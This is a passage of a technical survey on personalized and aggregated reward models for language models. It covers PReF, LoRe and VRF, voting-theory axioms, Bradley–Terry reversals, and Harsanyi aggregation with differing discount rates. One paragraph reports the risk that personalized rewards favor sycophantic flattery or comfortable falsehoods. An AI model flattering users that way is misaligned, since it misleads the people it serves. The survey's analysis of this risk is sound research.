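Shenfeld and colleagues independently developed the same linear form, which they call PReF, and concentrate on two practical problems. The first is that training fits the features and weights at the same time, and multiplying them makes the optimization non-convex. Different random starts therefore lead to models of very different quality.

To find good starting values for training, they arrange the raters' choices in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses. A singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, which supply the initial weights and feature differences. Training then refines both, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied much more between runs without either the starting values or the penalty.

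PReF must also choose what to ask a new user. As in the driving example, it uses the curvature of the loss to find the combination of weights that the answers so far determine least well. It then generates a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The table of choices requires many raters to judge the same pairs, and most public datasets don't have such overlap. The researchers therefore relied mainly on users simulated by language models. In their Attributes dataset, for example, each of 84 simulated users has two traits, such as a preference for concise and humorous answers.

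They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, according to the main text, although the appendix reports results for 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The features came from the simulated users in Attributes. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses, and PReF fitted the weights to the first 15. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

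The result is encouraging because features learned from simulated users carried over to real ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights. GPT-4o wrote each personalised response by revising its ordinary one in a particular style, and PReF chose among many such revisions, so the chosen styles may have appealed to most volunteers. Some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time and others were close to indifferent, which fits both this explanation and an effect of the personal weights. A fairer test would compare a revision chosen with the volunteer's own weights against one chosen with the average volunteer's weights.

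### LoRe and a less favourable retest

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes its linear form from recommender systems. A film service can predict a customer's ratings by assuming that the table of all customers' ratings of all films is approximately the product of two much smaller tables, one for customers and one for films. Language models can produce far too many responses to list in a table, so LoRe replaces the film table with a function that computes features for any response. This function uses a learned linear map to compute a few features from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses internally to represent the response.

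LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. A user who dislikes formality can't have a negative weight on it, so the model needs another feature that rewards informality. The restriction also limits how well the weights can express how consistently a user chooses, since two users with the same tastes can no longer differ only in the length of w.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the choices of real and simulated users. On a set of Reddit posts with paired summaries, they trained on 20 annotators and adapted to 20 others with 50 comparisons each. On PRISM, a survey of conversations between language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries, they adapted to 643 new people with an average of fewer than four comparisons each. For PersonalLLM, they simulated users by taking weighted sums of its ten reward models, so those users' preferences are also linear by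 construction.

A year later, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on the same three datasets alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives the accuracies both groups reported for new users. The PersonalLLM row is for the most diverse users, and the Reddit row is for 150 comparisons per training annotator.

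| Dataset | Shared reward, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared reward, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues | VRF, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared when Lee and colleagues retested it. They retrained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter language model, whereas Bose and colleagues' original test kept a larger reward model fixed and learned only a linear map. The larger model's stronger representation may explain part of the difference. Still, the original figure is surprisingly high for so few comparisons, given that Barreto and colleagues' model reached only 57.5% after three comparisons from users who never contradict themselves.

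Each group found its own method best, so neither is a neutral judge. With answers from real people, VRF beat the shared reward by only 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on the summaries. With simulated users, PReF scored 81.1% for new users, which was worse than the shared reward, and 94.4% for users in its training data. Until somebody reproduces the larger gains, a point or two is the safer estimate of what personal weights add for real raters.

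### Making the most of a few comparisons

The 2026 methods are meant to improve the estimate of w when a user has made very few comparisons. VRF represents each user by a normal distribution instead of a single point. An encoder turns each comparison into a distribution, and VRF multiplies these together, which gives the more certain ones more influence. VRF then measures the distance from the product to a shared distribution for each feature, and gives nearer features more weight.

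VRF also makes cautious predictions when the features disagree. Suppose the two features have equal weight, and one response leads by 2 on the first and trails by 1 on the second. The average lead is 0.5, which the usual formula turns into a 62% probability that the user prefers that response. VRF reduces this to 59% because the two differences are so far apart. On PRISM, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a shared reward. Some of this caution is misplaced, because the adjustment treats a user who really balances two conflicting features the same as one whose tastes are unclear.

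Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep a single w for each user but learn the starting weights from which it is fitted. Training repeatedly simulates a new user. It fits w in a few steps from the shared starting weights using some of that user's comparisons, tests it on the rest, and adjusts both the starting weights and the features to improve later fits. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more, so that a good average doesn't hide poor predictions for them. Good starting weights should help most when a user has given only one to five comparisons, the range in which Barreto and colleagues' model did worse than a shared reward. Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on real raters' comparisons.

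Other recent work moves away from fixed weights. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a language model generate its judgements, and groups users with similar preferences into prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback. Standard personalised reward models need a persistent identifier or a history for each user, so *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) adapts them to work from a written description of the user.

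### Can a learned feature be a human criterion?

The linear-map ambiguity also applies to these learned features, and Shenfeld and colleagues note it for their own method. Barreto and colleagues' claim that each feature "can be interpreted as a criterion used by humans to express their preferences" is therefore too strong. Under that interpretation, a feature's weight would show how much a user values the criterion.

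LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, but this doesn't make the features and weights unique either. Suppose the features are formality f and brevity b, and one user cares only about f and another only about b. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training could equally well learn the features 1.5f − 0.5b and 1.5b − 0.5f, with weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). These weights also satisfy the restriction and give every response the same reward as before, but they make each user appear to care about both formality and brevity.

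To interpret their learned features, Shenfeld and colleagues found the directions along which the features of the Attributes responses varied most, and showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each. GPT-4 described some of these directions as informal versus formal, or concise versus elaborate, much like the traits the researchers had given the simulated users. This is good evidence that the features as a group contain those traits, but weaker evidence about any single direction, because recombining the features can change which directions show the most variation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to supply a label whether or not a simple one existed.

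*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) designs its reward features to be legible, using a mixture of specialised reward models of which only a few are active at a time. It tested personalisation on five simulated users with 50 comparisons each. The sparse mixture adapted best, but a single reward already scored 92.4% on average, so there was little room to improve. The test measured only how well the mixture predicted choices, not whether people would interpret its parts correctly.

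An engineer can add features with a known meaning, such as a separate score for factual accuracy, but the weight on that score is hard to interpret if a learned feature also responds to accuracy. It is safer to change one quality of a response and measure how its total reward changes.

### From weights to responses

The simplest way to use w is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model generates n responses, the reward model scores each one by w·φ, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged, so one copy can serve all users.

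Barreto and colleagues collected 40 responses to each test prompt from two versions of Gemma 2. They fitted weights to 30 comparisons from each simulated user, then used best-of-n, which picks the response with the highest reward out of n, with both the personal reward and the shared one. The simulated users more often preferred the response chosen using their personal reward, and its advantage grew as n increased. However, best-of-n can't produce a style that is missing from all n responses, and it takes n times as much computation as generating one response.

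Other methods apply the weights as the language model generates text. Bose and colleagues describe earlier work that trains one language model per feature and combines them using any given w. Barreto and colleagues suggest passing w to methods that build a policy for new weights without retraining, such as generalised policy improvement. Shenfeld and colleagues used a related approach on PRISM, where a separate estimate of future reward steers each word. With ten answers per user, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for responses that followed instructions written by the participants themselves. Language models imitating the participants both supplied the answers and judged the responses, so these figures may not hold for the real participants.

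A reward fitted to someone's choices will favour flattery or comfortable falsehoods if that person keeps choosing them. Barreto and colleagues warn of sycophancy and echo chambers, and suggest that data collection should separate differences of taste from the denial of facts. They also see best-of-n as a safeguard, because if all the candidate responses are accurate and ethical, the user's weights w mostly affect matters such as style. But if any of the n responses is inaccurate or unethical, the weights may select it.

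## One linear reward for raters who disagree

Giving each user separate weights avoids the question of what a single reward should be when people disagree. The question remains for most reward models, because they are trained on comparisons pooled from many raters and then used to score responses for everybody.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat this as a voting problem, which they call *linear social choice*. Each answer to a prompt is a candidate with a known feature vector φ. Each rater is a voter who ranks the answers by w·φ, where the weights w are private to that rater. A voting rule takes all the rankings and must return one weight vector, which then scores every answer, including those nobody rated.

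### Orders that no weights produce

When raters' preferences are combined into one linear reward, the resulting ranking must be one that some weight vector produces, whereas an ordinary election can rank the candidates in any order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a small example with three answers that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, but no weight produces any of the other four orders. If the feature is length and every rater likes the medium-length answer best, no weight on length can put it first.

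Adding the square of the length as a second feature solves this. The answers are then at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which are not on one line, so each of the six orders has weights that produce it. In general, d features are enough to produce every order of up to d + 1 answers, as long as the answers' feature vectors are affinely independent. With more answers than that, some orders are impossible. Two features, for example, can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 orders of ten answers.

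### Two tests from voting theory

Ge and colleagues judge voting rules by two main tests, or *axioms*. *Pareto optimality* requires the rule to rank answer C above answer D if every rater prefers C to D. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some order of the answers agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weight vector can produce that order, the rule outputs it.

Both conditions in the second test are needed. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as when three raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No order agrees with all three majorities, so the test imposes no requirement. There can also be a majority order that no linear reward can produce. In an example by Ge and colleagues, six specialist answers each score 1 or −1 on one of three features and 0 on the others, and an all-rounder scores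 1/4 on each. Three raters each rank a different specialist first and the all-rounder second, so the all-rounder beats every specialist by at least two votes to one. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest weight in absolute value. Some specialist always scores higher, because one of them has a reward equal to that largest absolute value.

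### Ten raters and four answers

The paper's main theorem is that fitting a linear reward to the raters' comparisons can fail both tests, even when every rater gives a complete ranking. The theorem covers any loss function ℓ, applied to the rejected answer's reward minus the chosen answer's, that is convex, can fall below its value at zero, and is either strictly convex or nondecreasing. The hinge and exponential losses meet these conditions, as does the Bradley–Terry loss, ln(1 + eˣ), so the failure isn't specific to the Bradley–Terry model.

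Suppose four answers have scores from 0 to 100 for detail and clarity. Nine of ten raters care only about detail and rank the answers A, B, C, D. The tenth cares only about clarity and ranks them C, D, B, A. All ten prefer C to D, since C is better on both features.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Bradley–Terry reward | Reward with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 10 | **2.21** | 77.5 |
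| B | 80 | 70 | 1.60 | **79.0** |
| C | 12 | 100 | −0.47 | 20.8 |
| D | 10 | 80 | −0.36 | 17.0 |

The best Bradley–Terry fit has weights of 0.027 on detail and −0.008 on clarity. It ranks D above C, though all ten raters prefer C, and it penalises clarity, which none of them dislikes.

The negative weight on clarity comes mainly from the comparison of A with B. To match a split of nine votes to one, A's reward would have to be about 2.2 higher than B's, but A has only 5 more points of detail. Detail alone would need a weight of 0.44, which would put A 33 ahead of D. The tenth rater prefers D to A, so a lead that large would add greatly to the loss. A negative weight on clarity adds less to the loss and also widens A's lead over B, because A has 60 fewer points of clarity. The nine raters prefer A only narrowly, but a ranking doesn't show how narrow each preference was, so their votes become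 strong evidence against a feature they ignore.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of w. Without the tenth rater, the weights could grow indefinitely and the fit would get every pair right. When raters disagree, weights that are too large increase the loss, so the fit has to keep w short and favor the comparisons that reduce the loss most. Comparisons between distant answers, or in a direction that many pairs share, have more influence on w. The unanimous preference for C over D has little influence because it is a single comparison between two close answers.

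They show that the budget alone can cause a reversal, even without disagreement. A single rater has weights (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and ranks three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ), where δ is very small. The rater prefers the third answer to the second. If w must have length 1, the best fit points almost exactly along the first feature, because only the first answer is far from the others. This fit ranks the second answer above the third. A penalty on large weights, as in the personalised method PReF, is a softer version of the same limit.

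### The proof and its slip

The published proof starts with three answers whose feature vectors are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of raters ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. If the majority is two thirds of the raters, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are (0.468, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the fitted reward.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of a and b are a tiny distance ε to the left of the originals, and the copy of c, called c′, is at (−ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues assign rankings in which every rater prefers c′ to c. The copies are so close to the originals that they mostly repeat existing comparisons, so the best weights barely change. Those weights give c′ a reward of about −0.468ε, below c's reward of 0. The researchers prove that a suitable majority and suitable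 copies exist for every loss in the class.

The proof wrongly uses weights of (1, 1) for the majority's ranking. These give c′ a reward of −(1 − δ)ε, which puts it below c. Weights of (1, 2/δ) produce the stated ranking, and the theorem still holds. This is presumably the incorrect but correctable weight vector that Nasipuri and colleagues mention in a footnote.

The reversal depends on the shared weights. If the Bradley–Terry model could give each answer its own reward, with no features, it would always rank one answer above another when all raters preferred it. With equally many comparisons of every pair, it would rank answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. In the example, C would get 12 points and D would get 2. But the model would have no reward for a new answer, and the Borda count can still contradict the majority's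 preference on some pairs.

### Averaging the weights themselves

If the raters' true weights were known, averaging them would be a much simpler rule that respects unanimity. If every rater prefers C to D, then w·(φ(C) − φ(D)) is positive for each rater's w. The average weight vector gives the average of these values, which is positive, so it also ranks C above D.

In the example, nine raters have weights (1, 0) and the tenth has (0, 1), which average to (0.9, 0.1). The last column of the table shows the result. C is back above D, so averaging passes the first test. It fails the second because B is now above A, although nine of the ten raters prefer A. Ranking B above A may still be the better outcome, since the nine give up 5 points of detail and the tenth gains 60 points of clarity, a difference in size that a rule counting only votes ignores.

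However, a rule that uses only rankings cannot compute the average. The nine raters would give the same ranking if their weights were (1, 0.05), so their rankings don't determine the direction of their weight vectors. More comparisons could narrow down the direction, but no ranking can determine the length. The tenth rater would rank the answers the same way with weights of (0, 100), but the average would then be (0.9, 10), which gives that rater's ranking of C, D, B, A.

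An engineer could estimate each rater's weights separately, scale them to the same length and average the results. If all the raters prefer one option to another and their estimated weights reflect this, the average will too. This method needs enough comparisons from each rater, and scaling the weights to the same length decides, rather than measures, how much each person counts. The average also depends on the features' units, as the best of the three driving routes did. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason for adding people's utilities, but it doesn't determine how to scale them.

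### A sum that loses what both choices shared

Adding known weights can also select an outcome unlike either rater's choice. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an agent that moves once, to one of three states, and stays there. One reward gives the three features weights (1, 0, 0), and the other gives them (0, 1, 0). The two rewards lead the agent to different states, but both states have the third feature. The sum, (1, 1, 0), leads it to the remaining state, which lacks that feature.

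States with features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0) behave this way. The third state is worth 1.6 under the summed weights, and the other two are worth 1 each.

Choosing the third state overrules no unanimous preference, because each rater likes it better than the other's favourite. If the weights are right, neither rater cares about the third feature, and the third state is a good compromise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues worry that the weights are wrong, since both rewards may come from imperfect inference. The fact that both rewards lead to states with the third feature may then be the best available evidence that the feature matters. For example, if the feature is "the kitchen is not on fire", an agent should be reluctant to drop it just because it is missing from two incomplete lists of weights.

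*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* combines the behaviour that two reward functions produce instead of combining their weights. It simulates one agent following each reward, mixes their trajectories in a random proportion, and uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution over rewards. An agent following any reward in the distribution gets feature totals between those of the two original agents, so a feature with the same total in both keeps that total. Whatever the true reward is, this agent does at least as well as the worse of the two originals.

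The method can't find the compromise, though. With the features above, an even mixture gives each rater an average of 0.5, while the third state gives each of them 0.8. The paper's toy kitchen has a similar trade-off. One reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. With this method, an agent that tries to keep its options open makes dough, which is useful for cake and toast but rules out pasta. With a variant that also includes rewards that take each weight from either of the two, the agent leaves the flour alone, since people might want pasta.

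### A Copeland rule for possible orders

Ge and colleagues first try to repair the fit by replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The loss then passes the majority test but still fails Pareto optimality, as does every other linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

The proof again uses an all-rounder, this time with 0.2 on each of four features, and eight specialists with 1 or −1 on one feature. A majority of five raters prefers the all-rounder to each specialist, but every weight vector ranks some specialist above it. For each specialist, there is a set of ballots with the same majorities in which all five raters prefer the all-rounder to that specialist. The rule depends only on the majorities, so it gives the same output for all these sets. That output ranks some specialist above the all-rounder, which reverses a unanimous preference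 in the set constructed for that specialist.

Their own rule therefore adds unanimity as an explicit constraint. It uses the *Copeland score*, the number of other answers that an answer beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that can go there. An answer can go there if some weight vector is consistent with the places already filled, the new one, and every unanimous preference. A linear program checks whether such a vector exists.

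The rule passes both tests. It also ranks an answer first whenever a majority of raters put it first, and the winner stays first if a rater moves it up their ballot. In the ten-rater example, it outputs A, B, C, D, which is the order the nine raters gave.

The rule has several drawbacks. The number of linear programs it requires grows with the square of the number of answers. Even when two groups of raters produce the same ranking under the rule, pooling their ballots can produce a different one. The rule also determines the order of only the answers that raters compared. Many weight vectors usually produce that order, and they can rank new answers differently.

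The rule also depends on the assumption that each rater's ranking is linear in the features, which guarantees that some weight vector satisfies all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without such a vector, the rule can't fill even the first place in the ranking. In the example with lengths 0, 1 and 2, it would return nothing if every rater liked the medium-length answer best.

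### Richer rewards and more balanced comparisons

Both tests can still fail when the reward is more flexible than a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for linear raters and a reward that is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. Their example for degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. Two thirds of the raters care only about the first feature, x, and one third only about the second, y.

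The construction starts with two answers in the same place. If every answer could have its own reward, certain rewards would minimise the loss, and the other answers are positioned so that the function −x − y gives exactly those rewards. Any other polynomial of degree d that did equally well would have to agree with −x − y at more points than its degree allows, so −x − y is the only best fit. The last step moves one of the two coinciding answers slightly up on both features. Every rater now prefers it to the other, but if the move is small enough, the best polynomial still gives it the lower reward. Near that pair, the reward falls with both features, although no rater dislikes either feature.

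They extend the Pareto failure to neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and with suitable limits on the parameters. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the cube of the width.

These theorems apply when the size of the model is fixed before the data are chosen. For a fixed set of answers, a flexible enough polynomial could give every answer its own reward, and the Pareto failure would disappear for those answers. But no fixed amount of flexibility is enough for every dataset. Real preference data contain far more than 112 answers, and how often they are arranged in a way that causes the failure is an open question.

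Changing the comparisons is more promising in theory. Under suitable assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality with a linear reward when the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. No direction then gets more than its share of the budget. The guarantee also covers answers outside the data, though the majority test can still fail. Real answers to a prompt won't be spread so evenly, but an engineer could choose or reweight pairs to come closer without changing the rest of the training procedure.

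### An allowance for each answer

Nasipuri and colleagues accept that the right order may be impossible for any weight vector and measure how far out of reach it is. They give each answer c its own adjustment s_c, called *slack*:

r(c) = w·φ(c) + s_c

When the lengths are 0, 1 and 2 and the weight is 1, a slack of 1.001 on the medium answer puts it first. A linear program chooses the weights and slacks that minimize the total slack while keeping every unanimous choice and every majority choice at least a margin η ahead of its rival. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the program could meet the margins by scaling up the weights. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some majority pairs, but never a unanimous one.

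The adjusted reward passes both tests for any set of ballots, whether or not the raters are linear. But a new answer has no slack, so it has to be scored with w alone, which isn't guaranteed to pass either test. Minimizing the total slack can even produce a bad w. In one of the paper's examples, four answers have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the single rater ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The total slack is smallest with a small negative weight, which on its own reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight reverses only two.

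A second program therefore adds a penalty, multiplied by λ, for each pair on which w alone falls short of the margin. Raising λ puts more emphasis on the weights that engineers can use and allows more slack. The penalty grows with the shortfall because counting reversed pairs exactly would make the problem much slower to solve. As a result, the program reduces reversals but does not always minimize them.

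### Five people, four statements

The researchers tested both programs on rankings from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation by Tessler and colleagues (2024). In each of its 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. A fixed language model turned each statement into 768 features. Each trial used 500 elections. The table compares the Bradley–Terry fit with the second program, scored without its slack.

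| Pairs reversed | Bradley–Terry | Second program, weights only |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.51% | **1.39%** |
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | **0.44%** |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | **1.72%** |

The reversal rate fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. The paper calls this a 16.12% reduction, but it is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, which removes about 92% of the reversals. The second program was also faster, taking 12 minutes instead of 50.

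The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting, and 768 weights can fit 500 elections closely, so the counts don't show how well either reward would rank statements on a new topic. The new method also requires the same margin whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two. Bradley–Terry treats a three-to-two vote as weak evidence and will reverse it to fit a clearer vote elsewhere, which raises its count of reversals but may be reasonable.

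The unanimous pairs are a better guide to how much the worst-case theorems matter. The percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the 3,000 or so pairs in each trial were unanimous. Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of these roughly 750 pairs, and the second program reversed about 3. Unanimous reversals therefore occur in ordinary data but are uncommon. Some may not have the cause described in the theorem, because real people's rankings need not be linear in 768 numbers from a language model.

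Larger groups of raters have fewer unanimous preferences that a single reward could violate. If each rater independently prefers the better of two answers 95% of the time, five raters all agree on 77% of such pairs and fifty raters on only 8%. The proofs also rely on pairs of answers with very similar features. In the example of ten raters, C's detail score was only 2 points above D's, and if C's score had been 20 instead of 12, the Bradley–Terry fit would have ranked C above D. Choosing the wrong one of two answers with similar features often causes only a small loss, but the loss can be large if the features barely reflect an important difference, such as a wrong dose in otherwise identical medical advice.

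Hollender and Kraiczy think the theorems apply most directly when the voters are written principles instead of people. In constitutional training, a developer lists a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and collects comparisons under each. With only two or three voters, unanimity is common, and overruling it is hard to defend. A reward fitted to those comparisons could score an answer above the alternative even though it is less helpful and more toxic.

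## Combining principals with different discount rates or beliefs

Suppose an agent knows how much every plan is worth to each of its *principals* (the people or organisations it acts for), not just how raters rank the plans. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a strong argument for adding those values with fixed weights. But if the principals discount the future at different rates, the sum may not be the value of any single reward. And if they hold different beliefs, fixed weights can lead to a policy that every principal expects to be worse for them than another policy.

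### Harsanyi's theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in a form that suits reinforcement learning. Each individual and the group rank plans and lotteries over plans. Every ranking must satisfy the expected-utility axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: it has no cycles, mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse their order (*independence*), and nothing is infinitely more important than something else (*continuity*). A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders lotteries by the expected value of some value function V.

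The theorem adds one assumption that links the group to its members, called *Pareto indifference*. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that

V_group = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_nV_n

for some constant c and some fixed weights.

The driving routes show why the sum has to be linear. Suppose one passenger cares only about speed and another only about quiet, so route A is worth (10, 2) to them and route C is worth (2, 10). A fair coin flip between A and C is worth (6, 6), and by the expected-utility axioms its value to the group is the average of the group's values for A and C. If another route is worth (6, 6) for certain, both passengers are indifferent between it and the coin flip, so the group must be as well. The group's value at (6, 6) is therefore halfway between its values at (10, 2) and (2, 10). The same argument applies to any two options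 at any odds, and only a linear function satisfies all the resulting conditions. The max-min and lexicographic goals, which no single reward can express, avoid this conclusion because max-min violates independence and lexicographic ordering violates continuity.

Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when a group violates unanimity slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the group's value is then close to a weighted sum of its members' values.

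The theorem does not specify the weights. Pareto indifference allows negative weights, which Pitis accepts so that a group can go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger principle, under which the group must prefer whatever some members prefer and none oppose, makes all the weights positive.

The theorem also does not make one person's utility comparable with another's. Each person's utility, like the raters' weights, can be rescaled without changing that person's preferences, so equal weights have no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person.

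Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, set every person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then add up the scores. They use an example by Pearce about five children to show that the result depends on which plans set the scale. Under plan x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 each and the fifth is cured. If only these two plans set the scale, x scores 4 and y scores 1. But if the scale also includes imaginable plans in which one of the other four dies, losing one toy barely lowers each of their scores, and y scores nearly 5 against 4 for x. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from axioms that differ over which plans may affect the comparison, so someone must still choose which plans to include.

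Economists have also disputed what the theorem implies about equality, a debate that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces back to the 1960s. If two people need the same dose of medicine and the weighted sum is the same whoever gets it, then tossing a coin scores the same as giving it to one of them outright, though many people would find the coin toss fairer.

### Work and play

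Harsanyi's theorem adds values, whereas multi-objective reinforcement learning usually adds rewards. If all principals have the same discount factor γ, there is no difference:

w₁ Σ γᵗr₁ + w₂ Σ γᵗr₂ = Σ γᵗ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)

The group's value is then the value of a single reward, which is a weighted sum. Pitis points out that this gives linear scalarisation a principled justification. However, if the principals' discount factors differ, there is no common γᵗ to factor out.

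Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two objectives' values with equal weights.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
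| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, the agent values playing today at 0.5 and playing tomorrow at 0.25, while it values working today at 0.3 and working tomorrow at 0.27. But the next day, it again compares 0.5 with 0.3. If it replans every day, it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

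No single reward for work and play can fix this. The situation is the same every day, so the best plan is always to choose whichever activity has the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, all plans tie.

### Why the discounts must agree

The replanning agent violates *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences the agent will have tomorrow. Pitis proves that no method of combining preferences can satisfy dynamic consistency, the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference together. The proof assumes that the method must work for any set of individual preferences, including ones with different discount factors, and that each individual must be able to influence the result.

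The proof compares two plans that start with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let d₁ be how much better the first continuation is than the second for principal 1, counted from the next step, and let d₂ be the same for principal 2. The group's preference between the full plans can be calculated in two ways:

add today's values: w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂

add tomorrow's values, then discount: γ_G(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

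Here γ_G is the group's discount factor, and the reward for the shared first action cancels out. The two results must be equal for every pair of continuations. If principal 1 is indifferent, d₁ is zero and γ_G must equal γ₂. If principal 2 is indifferent, γ_G must equal γ₁. Both can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Pitis uses random mixtures to find two continuations between which only one principal is indifferent. Suppose principal 1 prefers Π to Λ and Λ to Ω. Some mixture of Π and Ω is then exactly as good as Λ for principal 1, and Pitis chooses preferences for which principal 2 is not indifferent between that mixture and Λ. The theorem therefore needs at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

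### One extra number per objective

The second calculation uses the same weights tomorrow as today, and Pitis escapes the impossibility by letting them change. After each step, every weight is multiplied by its own discount factor and divided by the group's:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ/γ_G

If the weights start equal and γ_G = 0.9, the weight on play falls to 0.56 after a day and the weight on work stays at 1. Tomorrow's play is then worth 0.28 and work 0.3, so the agent works, as it had planned. The reward is still a weighted sum of the two original rewards, but the weights depend on what has happened so far.

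If an agent stored its whole history, the number of states would grow exponentially with the history's length. Pitis's method adds only one number per objective to the state, which makes the reward Markovian again. If the discount factors are constant, a step count is enough. The theorem does not determine γ_G, but its value doesn't affect the plan here because it scales both weights equally.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) works out how such plans behave in larger problems. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million every year after. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

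| Years before expanding | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. An agent that started the calculation afresh each year would always decide to wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand. Without a count of the years, the agent does better by choosing at random. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, the total is 13.67. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, which would yield only 13.25.)

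Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is always enough, and that the best plan eventually follows the most patient principal, using the others' preferences only to break ties. Their algorithm finds this long-run policy first, then works backwards through the early steps, where departing from it can still improve the plan. It runs in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one family of examples, discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21, which differ by about 0.0025, require it to look 762 steps ahead. Leaving out the counter makes the plan worse, and finding the best plan without one is NP-hard even with two principals who receive identical rewards, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

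### Living with yesterday's plan

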